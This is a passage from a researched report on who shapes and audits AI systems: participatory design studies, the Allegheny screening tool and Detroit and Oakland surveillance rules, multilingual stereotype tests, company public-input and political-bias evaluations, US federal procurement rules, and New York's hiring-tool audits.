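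Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined how much power participants get in practice. They searched computing and AI conference proceedings and selected 80 papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. Two of the researchers coded each paper by why people took part, what they could influence, who they were and how they contributed. On each point, they placed the project on a scale from consulting people, through including and collaborating with them, to letting them own the process.

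| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let people shape the user interface | 80 |
| Aimed to match the system to people's preferences or values | 52 |
| Involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Took input on the model's type, inputs, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Let people rule out AI | 0 |
| Left the choice of participants to the project's leaders | 74 |
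| Worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved community members from beginning to end | 3 |

The zero is weak evidence because the sample contains only papers about designing an AI system, so a project that residents stopped at the outset would be unlikely to appear in it. The two eights are more informative, because choices about a system's purpose, objective and thresholds do much to determine who gets hurt. The review covers published research, so it can't show how often companies and public bodies consult people. It also counts what researchers invited people to do, which may differ from what changed as a result.

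*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy website, cites a review of 80 participatory projects without naming it. This is almost certainly the review by Delgado and colleagues, since the number and the main finding match. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites that review as covering "more than 80 papers", although it covers exactly 80. All three works therefore rely on the same count.

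### Unpaid work and stand-ins

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use people's involvement to give a project legitimacy it hasn't earned. They also point out that people already work for AI companies without pay, often without knowing it. Anyone who sorts photos to get past a website's security check is labelling data, and drivers who use Google Maps supply data for its traffic predictions. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who agree.

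Paying every map user may be impractical, but a company can pay a panel. If rejected applicants spend an evening explaining where a hiring screen goes wrong, the firm gets advice it would otherwise have to buy from a consultant. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that anyone judging a participatory project should consider who mainly benefits from it. A speech-recognition company that collects recordings from Black speakers may reduce its errors for them, but it also gets a better product to sell, and the speakers get no say in how that product is used.

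Affected people often have no direct part in the design. Delgado and colleagues describe teachers who played children in the design of a robot, and actors who played patients for a health chatbot. One interviewee recruited colleagues from the same demographic group as the intended users, but admitted that technology company employees may not be typical of that group. In other projects, user researchers talked to participants and passed on what they heard. An interviewee on one such project "hardly got to talk to them at all".

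Some teams train a model to vote in people's place. This saves time when a service makes a hundred decisions a day, but the model preserves opinions that people may later change. In one project on allocating resources, participants at first favoured their own neighbourhoods. As they compared cases, they began to consider poverty and other people's needs, and many ended with different priorities. A model trained on their first answers would have misrepresented them by the end.

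Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects, and several defended limited participation. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours", and thought this was better than nothing. People have jobs and families, and few would want to attend every design meeting. But two hours of comments can be worse than nothing if the organisation later cites them as the community's approval.

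### Three American cases

Pandey and Saxena try to explain why participation often changes little with what they call the "legibility trap", after the political scientist James Scott's idea that states simplify society to administer it. An agency accounts for participation through records, and it decides what to record before anyone speaks. Its forms have room for a worry about data security but not for a demand not to deploy the system, so that demand disappears from the record and officials never have to answer it. On this theory, better forms and friendlier meetings won't help.

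They tested the idea on 22 documents: eight about a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seven about police cameras in Detroit, and seven about surveillance law in Oakland, California. Both researchers coded all 22, noting whose voice appeared, which words described people's input, how officials justified decisions, where the community's views came in the document, and what was missing.

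Since 2016, Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool when someone reports possible child neglect. The tool uses county records, including those on mental health treatment and jail bookings, to produce a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the chance that a judge will remove the child from home within two years. Staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. A score of 18 or more generally makes an investigation the default, but a supervisor can override this.

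The county says community engagement is a priority and lists six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena object that the "community" in its documents consists of professionals, such as service providers, foundations and a judge, while the families appear only as data. They add that the county's ethical review focused on accuracy and did not address whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child.

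In Detroit, the police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval, and linked the technology to a camera network called Project Green Light. Opponents campaigned against it for years. When the council voted on the contract in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told members that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. In Pandey and Saxena's reading, the council treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against another.

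A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances", which the police define. Petty, a campaigner, called this "a predictable slippery slope" and said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly speaking without getting a real answer is itself a harm, because it wears down people's ability to act politically. Petty's exhaustion is consistent with their argument, but one person's words are weak evidence for a general theory.

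Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland as a partial exception. After residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. Under a later ordinance, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute the exception to four conditions: a power to refuse that existed before any particular dispute, a reviewing body outside the police, a burden of proof on the agency that wants the technology, and yearly reports on its use.

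### Can documents prove that officials filtered people out?

The documents are useful evidence of how an agency wants the public to see the process, because the agency chose what to publish. They can't show what people said in a meeting or whether an official changed the design afterwards. Scott Hollander, whose organisation KidsVoice represents children in the welfare system, attended several of the Allegheny meetings and gives a different account. He told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had heard the comments and thought "people took them seriously". Minutes could help settle this, and someone has filed a public records request for them on the website MuckRock.

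The Allegheny evidence also does not meet the study's own rules. Pandey and Saxena planned to include one document written by the community in each case, and to call a view missing only if another document in the collection contained it. All eight Allegheny documents come from the county or from people it hired. The evidence that families objected to treating poverty as risk comes from academic research outside the collection.

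Some of the supposedly missing objections are in the county's files. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned from Hornby Zeller Associates, reports that the meetings included a discussion of whether the tool might worsen racial or socioeconomic disparities. It also lists "consumer groups" among those the county informed, which may mean families who use the county's services. However, the outsiders the evaluators interviewed were all professionals, and one worked for a foundation that the county had approached for funding.

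A later county document, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), summarises a study in which 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers discussed such tools. They objected to wider surveillance of families, wanted families to have more influence over the tools, and thought the money would do more good if it went directly to families. The county concluded that the concerns "did not appear justified".

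To support its case, the county notes that before the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. It also cites research finding that, among the highest-risk reports, the tool cut the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Pandey and Saxena cite another study, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20% and that staff reduced it to 9%. The two studies are compatible because the first compares decisions before and after the tool arrived, and the second compares the tool's scores with what staff did with them.

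The county can fairly use data on racial gaps to answer a claim that the tool increases them, but those data don't address the objection of a parent who would rather see the money go to families. The tool's published development cost was $1,185,424.

The county also responded publicly to the charge, made by Virginia Eubanks in her book *Automating Inequality*, that the tool targets poor families. Its January 2018 statement isn't among the 22 documents. Eubanks (2018) replied that the tool has data on families who use public services but not on those who pay for private help, and quoted a county official as saying, "We definitely oversample the poor." The Allegheny County Department of Human Services points out in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that receiving public benefits lowers the score for 45% of families. Eubanks takes this to mean that it raises the score for the other 55%,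 though for some of them it may make no difference. She had asked for the weights that would show how each factor affects the score, but the county and its contractors refused to provide them.

The evidence from the other two cities has weaknesses too. The main source for Detroit's council debate is a radio station's report that quotes Petty, so her criticism did enter the public record. Pandey and Saxena also contrast a sentence in Allegheny's FAQ, in which the county "sought input", with a sentence in Oakland's ordinance that binds the council. But the wording would probably differ even if the two governments treated people identically, because laws impose duties while publicity describes achievements.

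A narrower version of their claim is better supported. Officials in Allegheny and Detroit heard the fundamental objections and rejected them, and they were not required to do more. Published accounts also tend to leave out what people's input changed. In its answers, Allegheny says community feedback influenced the project "throughout its development" but gives no example. Amsterdam's advice to its own staff omits the Participation Council's demand to stop, which fits the theory better than anything in the Allegheny files.

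### Who may speak for a group?

Hollander speaks for children, who may need the county to investigate when they are in danger, while parents who have done nothing wrong need protection from intrusive investigations. The same score affects both groups, so a county that consults only KidsVoice or only parents will hear about only one of these needs.

One way to choose representatives is by lot. Supporters of deliberative democracy want a random sample of people to hear evidence, question experts and discuss the options before giving a view. Random selection keeps officials from picking friendly participants, and deliberation lets people change their minds as they learn. This approach works less well when a system affects a small minority. If 3% of a county's adults have been through a child welfare investigation, a random panel of 30 adults will include none of them about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰).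 The county could draw the panel only from investigated families, but that would exclude everyone else who depends on the county to notice abuse.

Organised advocates know the subject, can read a contract and will still be there in three years. Petty's coalition kept pressing the issue in Detroit until it got an ordinance. However, nobody elected them, and people who join a campaign may hold stronger views than the people they speak for. An official can't dismiss their argument for those reasons alone, since it may still be right, but needs other evidence before treating their position as the view of all Black residents or all parents.

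Members of any group will disagree. Suppose that 12 of 20 parents on a panel would accept a screening tool with stricter limits and eight would ban it. If the county reports only that "parents support the tool with safeguards", it leaves out the eight. It would do better to publish both positions with the numbers and reasons, and to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. If the eight expect the tool to increase needless investigations, a trial can test that. But a trial can't settle whether the county has the right to score families at all, so if that is their objection, whoever makes the decision should answer it directly.

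According to the OECD.AI article, gender, age and ethnicity also influence who takes part within a group and whose views are taken seriously. A mother whose case is still open might not criticise the county in front of its staff, so a single public meeting can make a group look more united than it is.

### The case for leaving it to elected government

Councillors answer to everyone, including the crime victims, taxpayers and neglected children who never come to a meeting. They can also compare a screening tool with other uses of the money, such as more caseworkers or direct help for families, which a panel on one tool usually can't do. Voters who dislike the result can replace the councillors but not a panel of volunteers, so giving the panel a veto would let a few unelected people overrule everybody else.

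On this view, participation in Detroit worked as it should. Petty and her allies made their case in public to the city's elected officials, and the fact that they lost the vote doesn't show that the officials didn't listen.

Pandey and Saxena answer that this assumes a state that treats all its citizens as equals, and the people whom the state mainly watches and disciplines don't see it that way. Other objections are more practical. Voters almost never choose a councillor because of one software contract. Children and many migrants can't vote, and a majority may be happy to accept errors that affect other people. Elected politicians are also often barely involved in the decision. Detroit's police signed their contract without the council, and Amsterdam's councillors learned of the welfare pilot when it was about to begin.

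The democratic argument therefore supports giving elected councils the final decision on government systems, but it offers little support for leaving that decision to officials who say they act on a council's behalf. It also doesn't apply to private lenders or employers, because applicants didn't elect the managers of these organizations.

Oakland's arrangement answers much of the democratic objection because the commission only advises the elected council, which makes the decisions. Affected people therefore don't hold the "binding no" that Pandey and Saxena praise. On Arnstein's ladder, the commission is not far above Amsterdam's Participation Council. It differs in that Oakland's elected council can't lawfully act until it has considered the commission's advice.

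### Timing, authority, money and independence

Affected people are most likely to change a system if they are consulted before an organisation signs a contract. By the time Detroit's council voted on facial recognition in 2020, the police had been using it for about three years, and refusing meant taking away a tool that officers relied on. In the review by Delgado and colleagues, 57 of the 68 projects that asked for people's preferences or values did so only once, typically after the team had decided what the system was for.

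Even early advice needs some authority behind it. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected a year before the live pilot, but the city could proceed anyway. A duty to consider advice and give reasons is weaker than a veto, but it forces officials to address a demand not to deploy. Emergency exceptions can undo much of this duty's effect if the agency that wants the technology also defines the emergency. Oakland's and Detroit's laws both have such an exception.

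It isn't clear how much Oakland's rules have changed what the city buys. Pandey and Saxena give no example of a surveillance system that the council refused, and all four of their conditions come from a single city, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. By 2021, 25 US jurisdictions had passed some version of these surveillance laws. Comparing what their police bought before and after the laws passed would be a much better test than comparing the wording of documents.

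Who can keep taking part depends on money. Oakland's commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to get information from city departments. Allegheny's published costs cover four contracts, for the model, the technology and two evaluations. They list nothing for community participants, although staff may have paid for meetings from another budget. In Malawi, researchers are building a voice-based crisis reporting system with community councils. The OECD.AI article reports that travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. The councils are meant to oversee data, updates and deployment for as long as the system runs, so those costs will continue after launch. The project is at an early stage, and its organisers don't yet know whether such councils can decide quickly enough in an emergency.

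Reviewers' independence matters most when they ask for something the agency doesn't want to give. Amsterdam was able to abolish its Participation Council. Oakland's commission had a legal basis, but the police still failed to provide documents it had requested, according to a 2021 lawsuit by the campaign group Secure Justice. The group could sue the city because the ordinance made complying with the commission's request a legal duty. Families in Allegheny County who wanted to see the weights behind their scores had no comparable law.

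## Who should define bias in general-purpose chatbots?

Allegheny County knows the one purpose of its screening tool and which families it scores, but a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed use or set of affected people. The same chatbot might help a teacher in Texas plan a lesson and an employer in Berlin summarise job applications. Most of its answers don't involve a yes-or-no decision, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them.

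A foundation model is a model that others can adapt to many tasks. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that such models separate the people who build a system from those it affects. An engineer working on a hiring screen knows it will affect applicants and can ask some of them what they think. The developer of a foundation model can't list its uses in advance, and often doesn't see them later because another company has built the model into its own product. That company inherits the model's biases and may know little about the training data.

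If an employer asks a chatbot to pick 40 of 200 applicants, the employer could calculate the impact ratio, but the developer couldn't, because it has neither the list of applicants nor the result. Developers and researchers therefore mostly test a model's general tendencies, such as whether it repeats stereotypes or favours one side in politics. Someone first has to decide what counts as a stereotype or a political side.

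### A stereotype test in 16 languages

Most tests for stereotypes are in English. Early attempts to cover other languages translated the English tests, but a translated stereotype may mean nothing in another culture, and translation leaves out stereotypes that only local people know. Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *SHADES* by having speakers of each language write the test.

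Twenty speakers of eight languages, who had joined a project to build an open multilingual model, began collecting stereotypes. The group grew to 43 speakers of 16 languages, with at least two contributors for each language, including a native speaker. They wrote down every stereotype they could think of from places where they had lived, and agreed through discussion on what should count as one. They translated each stereotype into English, which they all spoke, and from English into the other languages. They then marked the regions where people would recognise it. "Kids are pure at heart", first written in Hindi, was familiar in more than 30 regions. The finished set has 304 stereotypes.

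The contributors also wrote 443 contrasting sentences, such as "Girls like blue" to pair with "Boys like blue". They wrote these by hand because swapping one word often breaks the grammar. In French, for example, "nice" is *gentilles* for women but *gentils* for men.

The test measures which sentence of a pair a model finds more likely:

score = log P(S | B) / |S| − log P(C | B) / |C|

B is the opening that the two sentences share, S is the rest of the stereotype, and C is the rest of the contrast. |S| and |C| are the lengths of S and C in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. For example, the stereotype might be "nail polish is for girls", with "boys" as the contrast. If the model gives "girls" a probability of 3% and "boys" 2%, and each is one token, the score is ln(0.03) − ln(0.02) = 0.41, where zero would mean no preference.

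Mitchell and colleagues used this score to test five Qwen2 and Llama 3 models on gender stereotypes in English and Chinese, and found that all five reflected recognised stereotypes in both languages. The highest average score was 0.43, for the largest Qwen2 model on Chinese stereotypes about women, which means the stereotyped wording was about 1.5 times as likely per token as the contrasting wording.

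The researchers also asked five chat models whether they agreed with each stereotype. In Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Marathi, the models consistently failed to give meaningful answers, so the test didn't measure bias in those languages. Chat models used more reserved language than models without chat training. But when the researchers gave models everyday tasks, such as writing an essay, some stereotypes led to more stereotyped responses, especially those about nationality and those that weren't clearly negative.

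All these models are now far behind the best ones, but later research suggests the same. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews several multilingual tests and finds that stereotyping varies between languages with no single pattern. It also cites evidence that models that appear unbiased in explicit tests can retain biased associations.

### Whose community, and whose method?

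The contributors to *SHADES* had more control than most participants in AI research. They chose the content, helped settle the definitions, and all became authors of the paper. But most worked at universities or technology companies. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may lack stereotypes familiar to minorities within a region, and that an international collaboration is different from a local community building its own test.

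Later users of the test can also undo some of the contributors' choices. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) reuses the stereotypes, but its method requires that the group come before the attribute in the sentence and that the attribute's wording not depend on the group. Only 194 of the 304 stereotypes meet these conditions in English, and 158 in Chinese. "Working women can't be good mothers" fails because switching to men would also require changing "mothers" to "fathers". There are good technical reasons for these conditions, but they exclude a stereotype that many working women would probably want to test.

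Local people have different roles in other recent tests. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) builds 12,000 test items from Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. This preserves how people talk about groups, although the people who wrote the posts didn't design the test. The test also covers favourable stereotypes, which can still reduce people to their group. *StereoTales* (2026) has 23 models, including leading commercial ones, write stories in ten languages, and looks for links between characters' traits and their social groups. Its 247 human raters were all from the UK, so it can't show how people elsewhere would judge the same links.

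### What an average hides

*StereoTales* collected about eight ratings for each link, so a small group will often have no rater. Even when members of the group take part, averaging can hide what they think. Suppose 80 raters from a majority group and 20 from a minority group judge an answer, and 10% of the majority group and 70% of the minority group find it demeaning. Only 22% of all raters find it demeaning, so a developer who follows the majority vote will label the answer acceptable.

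Developers often use such labels in training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, and engineers train a second model to predict those choices. The chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Suresh and colleagues point out that most developers publish little about who the raters are. If the second model has no information about the raters, it can't learn that two groups want different answers.

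Disagreement can also disappear when models replace human raters. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which develops Claude, compared graders who judged whether a model had treated opposing political requests equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92% of cases and with another Claude model on 94%. Human graders agreed with each other on only 85% in a similar exercise. Anthropic treats the models' greater consistency as an advantage. That is reasonable if people disagreed out of carelessness, but if conservatives and liberals saw the same answers differently, the test should have measured that disagreement too. Anthropic doesn't report how the human graders split.

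### Asking a thousand people how a chatbot should behave

In 2023 Anthropic tried to base a model's rules on public opinion, an experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic's usual method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on proposed principles and could add their own. Four of the researchers then turned the results into a constitution. According to *C3AI* (2025), they selected principles based on the votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand.

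*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as or better than the one trained on Anthropic's, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Suresh and colleagues add that Anthropic kept the principles with high agreement and dropped divisive ones, such as those on whether a model should put individual or collective good first. This prevents a narrow majority from imposing its view but, like any choice by popularity, tends to leave out what matters only to a few. Good overall results also don't show that the model follows each principle, and *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models do so.

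OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a more international experiment, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third of the participants were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed five to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave.

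The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average doesn't show whether people in Kenya or India disagreed with the rules more often than Americans did.

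OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest because of principle or feasibility. Its own reviewers made these decisions, and it didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI had some reason not to adopt every preference, since participants judged each answer in isolation and couldn't see risks such as large-scale political manipulation. But it was also less willing to change its most authoritative rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most. Both companies' experiments were what Arnstein calls consultation.

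### When the government defines bias

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's requirement that models not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). An engineer who trains a model to avoid stereotypes may see this as removing a bias, while a supporter of the order may see it as adding one.

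The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025, in a memorandum known as M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
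- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The memorandum repeats the phrase "ideological dogmas" but leaves out the reference to DEI. It also gives no metric or threshold. Agencies must at least ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. For some uses they may also want the results of bias tests, or the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

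Agencies have implemented the memorandum differently. In a letter to its contracting officers, the Department of Energy (2026) defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Its contractors must test for both demographic and ideological bias, using test suites that the government defines or approves, and recheck their systems every year. The department can withhold payment if a contractor fails to correct a problem. The Pentagon's October 2026 guidance makes compliance mandatory but lets each part of the Pentagon adapt the contract language.

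The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, retreated from the memorandum's wording. Its final contract clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model answers factually. But the government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend their use at any time.

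### The arguments for and against the federal rules

The memorandum's stated aim is to increase public trust, and the Department of Energy cites the government's duty to serve all citizens equitably. Taxpayers of every party pay for these systems, so it is reasonable to expect a benefits office's chatbot not to lecture people about politics. The memorandum also covers only what agencies buy, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

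Critics object mainly to the lack of definitions. In August the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups asked GSA to remove the principles from its draft. They argued that the requirements were technically infeasible and open to political misuse, because officials could choose their own benchmarks for undefined terms (EPIC, 2026). A developer might then change its model to suit the current administration. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the technology companies with major objections to the draft, which included the principles.

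GSA's final clause addresses part of this criticism. It requires effort rather than perfect neutrality, and it limits the decommissioning costs that a contractor must pay if the government ends a contract for cause. The objection about discretion still applies, because the clause lets officials add "other factors" to the tests. A published set of questions, chosen by people from several parties, would make this discretion harder to misuse.

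The two principles can also conflict. An accurate answer about whether vaccines cause autism disadvantages one viewpoint, which the Department of Energy's clause appears to forbid, although the same clause requires factual answers. Most people would put accuracy first in that case. The choice is harder when people disagree about whether a question is factual, and whoever classifies the question largely decides which answer is neutral.

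### How two companies measure political bias

OpenAI describes its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month before Anthropic's. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's appeared as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The two companies define the problem differently:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | About 500, covering 100 topics, each worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, covering 150 topics |
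| What counts as bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, one-sided coverage, or unjustified refusal | Mainly giving one side better help than the other; separate scores for mentioning opposing views and for refusals |
| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models | Even-handedness of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |

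A chatbot that enthusiastically agreed with every user, left or right, could do well on Anthropic's main measure because it would help both sides equally. It would do badly on OpenAI's, which penalises amplifying a user's views. Both definitions are defensible, since Anthropic's suits a user who wants help with a persuasive essay and OpenAI's suits one who wants to understand an issue.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias, partly because few people ask about politics. At that rate, a service that gave a billion answers a day could still produce up to 100,000 biased ones. OpenAI found the worst bias when questions were emotionally charged, and strongly liberal wording had more effect than strongly conservative wording.

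Each company wrote its own definition and used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic also checked its results with other graders and published the test for others to repeat. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. This mattered most for Llama 4. The graders applied different standards of even-handedness even though they had the same instructions.

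Both tests also centre on American politics. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the main US parties. It says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but a test built on US topics won't show whether a model is fair about caste in India or language rights in Belgium. *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions OpenAI held with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, though these are again a form of consultation.

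### Can a language model stand in for people?

Surveying a thousand people is slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to use model-generated answers instead. In a small comparison, OpenAI's experiment tested two ways of turning the participants' rankings into new rules, one led by a researcher and one fully automated. The automated method could handle far more data. But in one conversation the researcher recognised that participants would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. Its results could also depend on which model interpreted the rules. OpenAI adds that too much automation may make the process less legitimate, because people find the automated parts harder to understand.

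Agreement between Anthropic's graders doesn't prove they are accurate either, since models trained on similar text may share mistakes. The same problem would affect a simulated survey. If the errors in any two simulated answers have a correlation of only 0.1, averaging 1,000 of them is about as reliable as averaging ten independent answers. A developer could mistake those 1,000 answers for a representative sample.

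A model asked to answer as an elderly woman from rural Poland, for example, may also produce a stereotype of her, which is what tests such as *SHADES* are designed to detect. Neither company compared a model's impersonation of a group with what members of that group said, so this evidence is indirect, and newer models may do better. For now, it is safer to use models for preparation, such as suggesting harms to ask about or finding confusing survey questions before real people see them. A model can't consent on anyone's behalf, even if it accurately predicts what they would say.

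### Can local participation work at this scale?

Suresh and colleagues argue that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how much affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every use. One reason is that the few companies that control the models have little incentive to share control. They often deny liability for what others do with their products, and an advisory board could expose them to criticism. The other reason is that people can apply little of what they know to general questions. A teacher can say a great deal about a tutoring tool in their own classroom, but little about whether "being respectful" matters more for a chatbot than "conveying clear intentions".

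Their solution adds two layers above the foundation model. The middle layer, called the "subfloor", serves a whole field, such as health care, and holds shared data, tests and rules. Nonprofits, unions or local governments could own it. The top layer is a single use, such as one hospital's chatbot, and patients and staff help decide whether to have the chatbot.

For software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients, for example, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects and accents and say which errors worry them most. A group in a Black community might ask for tests on maternal health, and one serving Asian American immigrants for tests on mental health. Engineers could use the recordings to adapt a shared speech model and check it regularly. Each clinic could then rely on those checks and concentrate on its own patients.

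Pooling also makes the measurements more reliable. If a clinic has 20 patients who speak a certain dialect, and the software makes a serious error in half of their records, the clinic's estimate of the error rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 1,000 patients from 50 such clinics, the margin falls to about three points.

This is a promising way to divide the work, but Suresh and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical cases, so nobody yet knows whether it works in practice. Someone would have to pay the patient groups for years. An adapted model can also keep biases from the model it was built on, and the developer may replace that underlying model after the groups have tested it. Hospitals could reduce this problem by buying together and writing conditions into the contract. The Department of Energy already requires advance notice of significant changes, and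 smaller buyers could ask for the same if their combined spending were large enough.

The arrangement is less useful to someone who uses a chatbot at home. A woman who asks one whether to apply for a promotion has no clinic or union acting between her and the developer, and no local group will have tested the advice she gets. She can change some settings or use another chatbot, but the developer still chooses the default behaviour.

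## Who should check a system in use and decide on the remedy?

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a test for political bias, ran it on their own models and published the results. A company knows its own system better than anyone else, but it also has an interest in the result. It can instead hire an outside firm to check the system, or open its records to outsiders. Regulators and researchers sometimes check a system whether or not the company invites them.

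| Auditor | Access | Independence | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Data, code and the people who built the system | Weak, since managers can shelve the results | The company |
| A hired firm | Whatever the contract provides | Limited, since the firm may want more work from the client | The company, its customer or a funder |
| Researchers, journalists and campaigners | Often only what any user can see | Strong, since they can publish without permission | Universities, charities and newsrooms |
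| A regulator | Records that the law lets it demand | Independent of the company, but not of the government | Taxpayers |

Researchers have examined the hiring tools of one vendor, pymetrics, in three of these ways. The company scored job applicants on how they played online games. Its own researchers found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US job discrimination rules. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company trained them under a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, later analysed 4.2 million applications under an agreement that gave pymetrics no veto over the research. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one in ten positions.

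These results could differ without anyone being dishonest. The company's researchers had added up the results from all positions, and the funded study had looked at how the company trained a few models. The third team chose its own question and had the data to answer it.

An independent auditor can do little without such data. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes Amnesty International's attempt to audit a government system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches records about the same person. Amnesty could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

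### New York's mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of whether a legal duty to audit works. Since July 2023, employers have needed a bias audit less than a year old for any covered automated hiring or promotion tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.6 meets the audit requirement as well as one with a ratio of 1.

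The auditor must be independent. Bias Audit USA's *NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Compliance Checklist* defines an independent auditor as a person or firm that does not use, develop or distribute the tool. But the employer commissions the audit, so an auditor known for asking awkward questions may lose business to a more accommodating one. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites several researchers who warn that companies may capture their auditors this way.

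When the city consulted the public on its draft rules, those who commented included the hospital group NYU Langone Health, the Future of Privacy Forum and the research institute Data & Society. One commenter on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* page asked the city to drop "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from its definition of a covered tool. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of the comments which concluded that industry lobbying had shaped the definition and helped keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the audits.

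The definition matters because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes how the city's rule narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies on a score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, for everyone who applies, can reasonably conclude that it needs no audit. Employers make this judgement themselves and don't have to disclose it.

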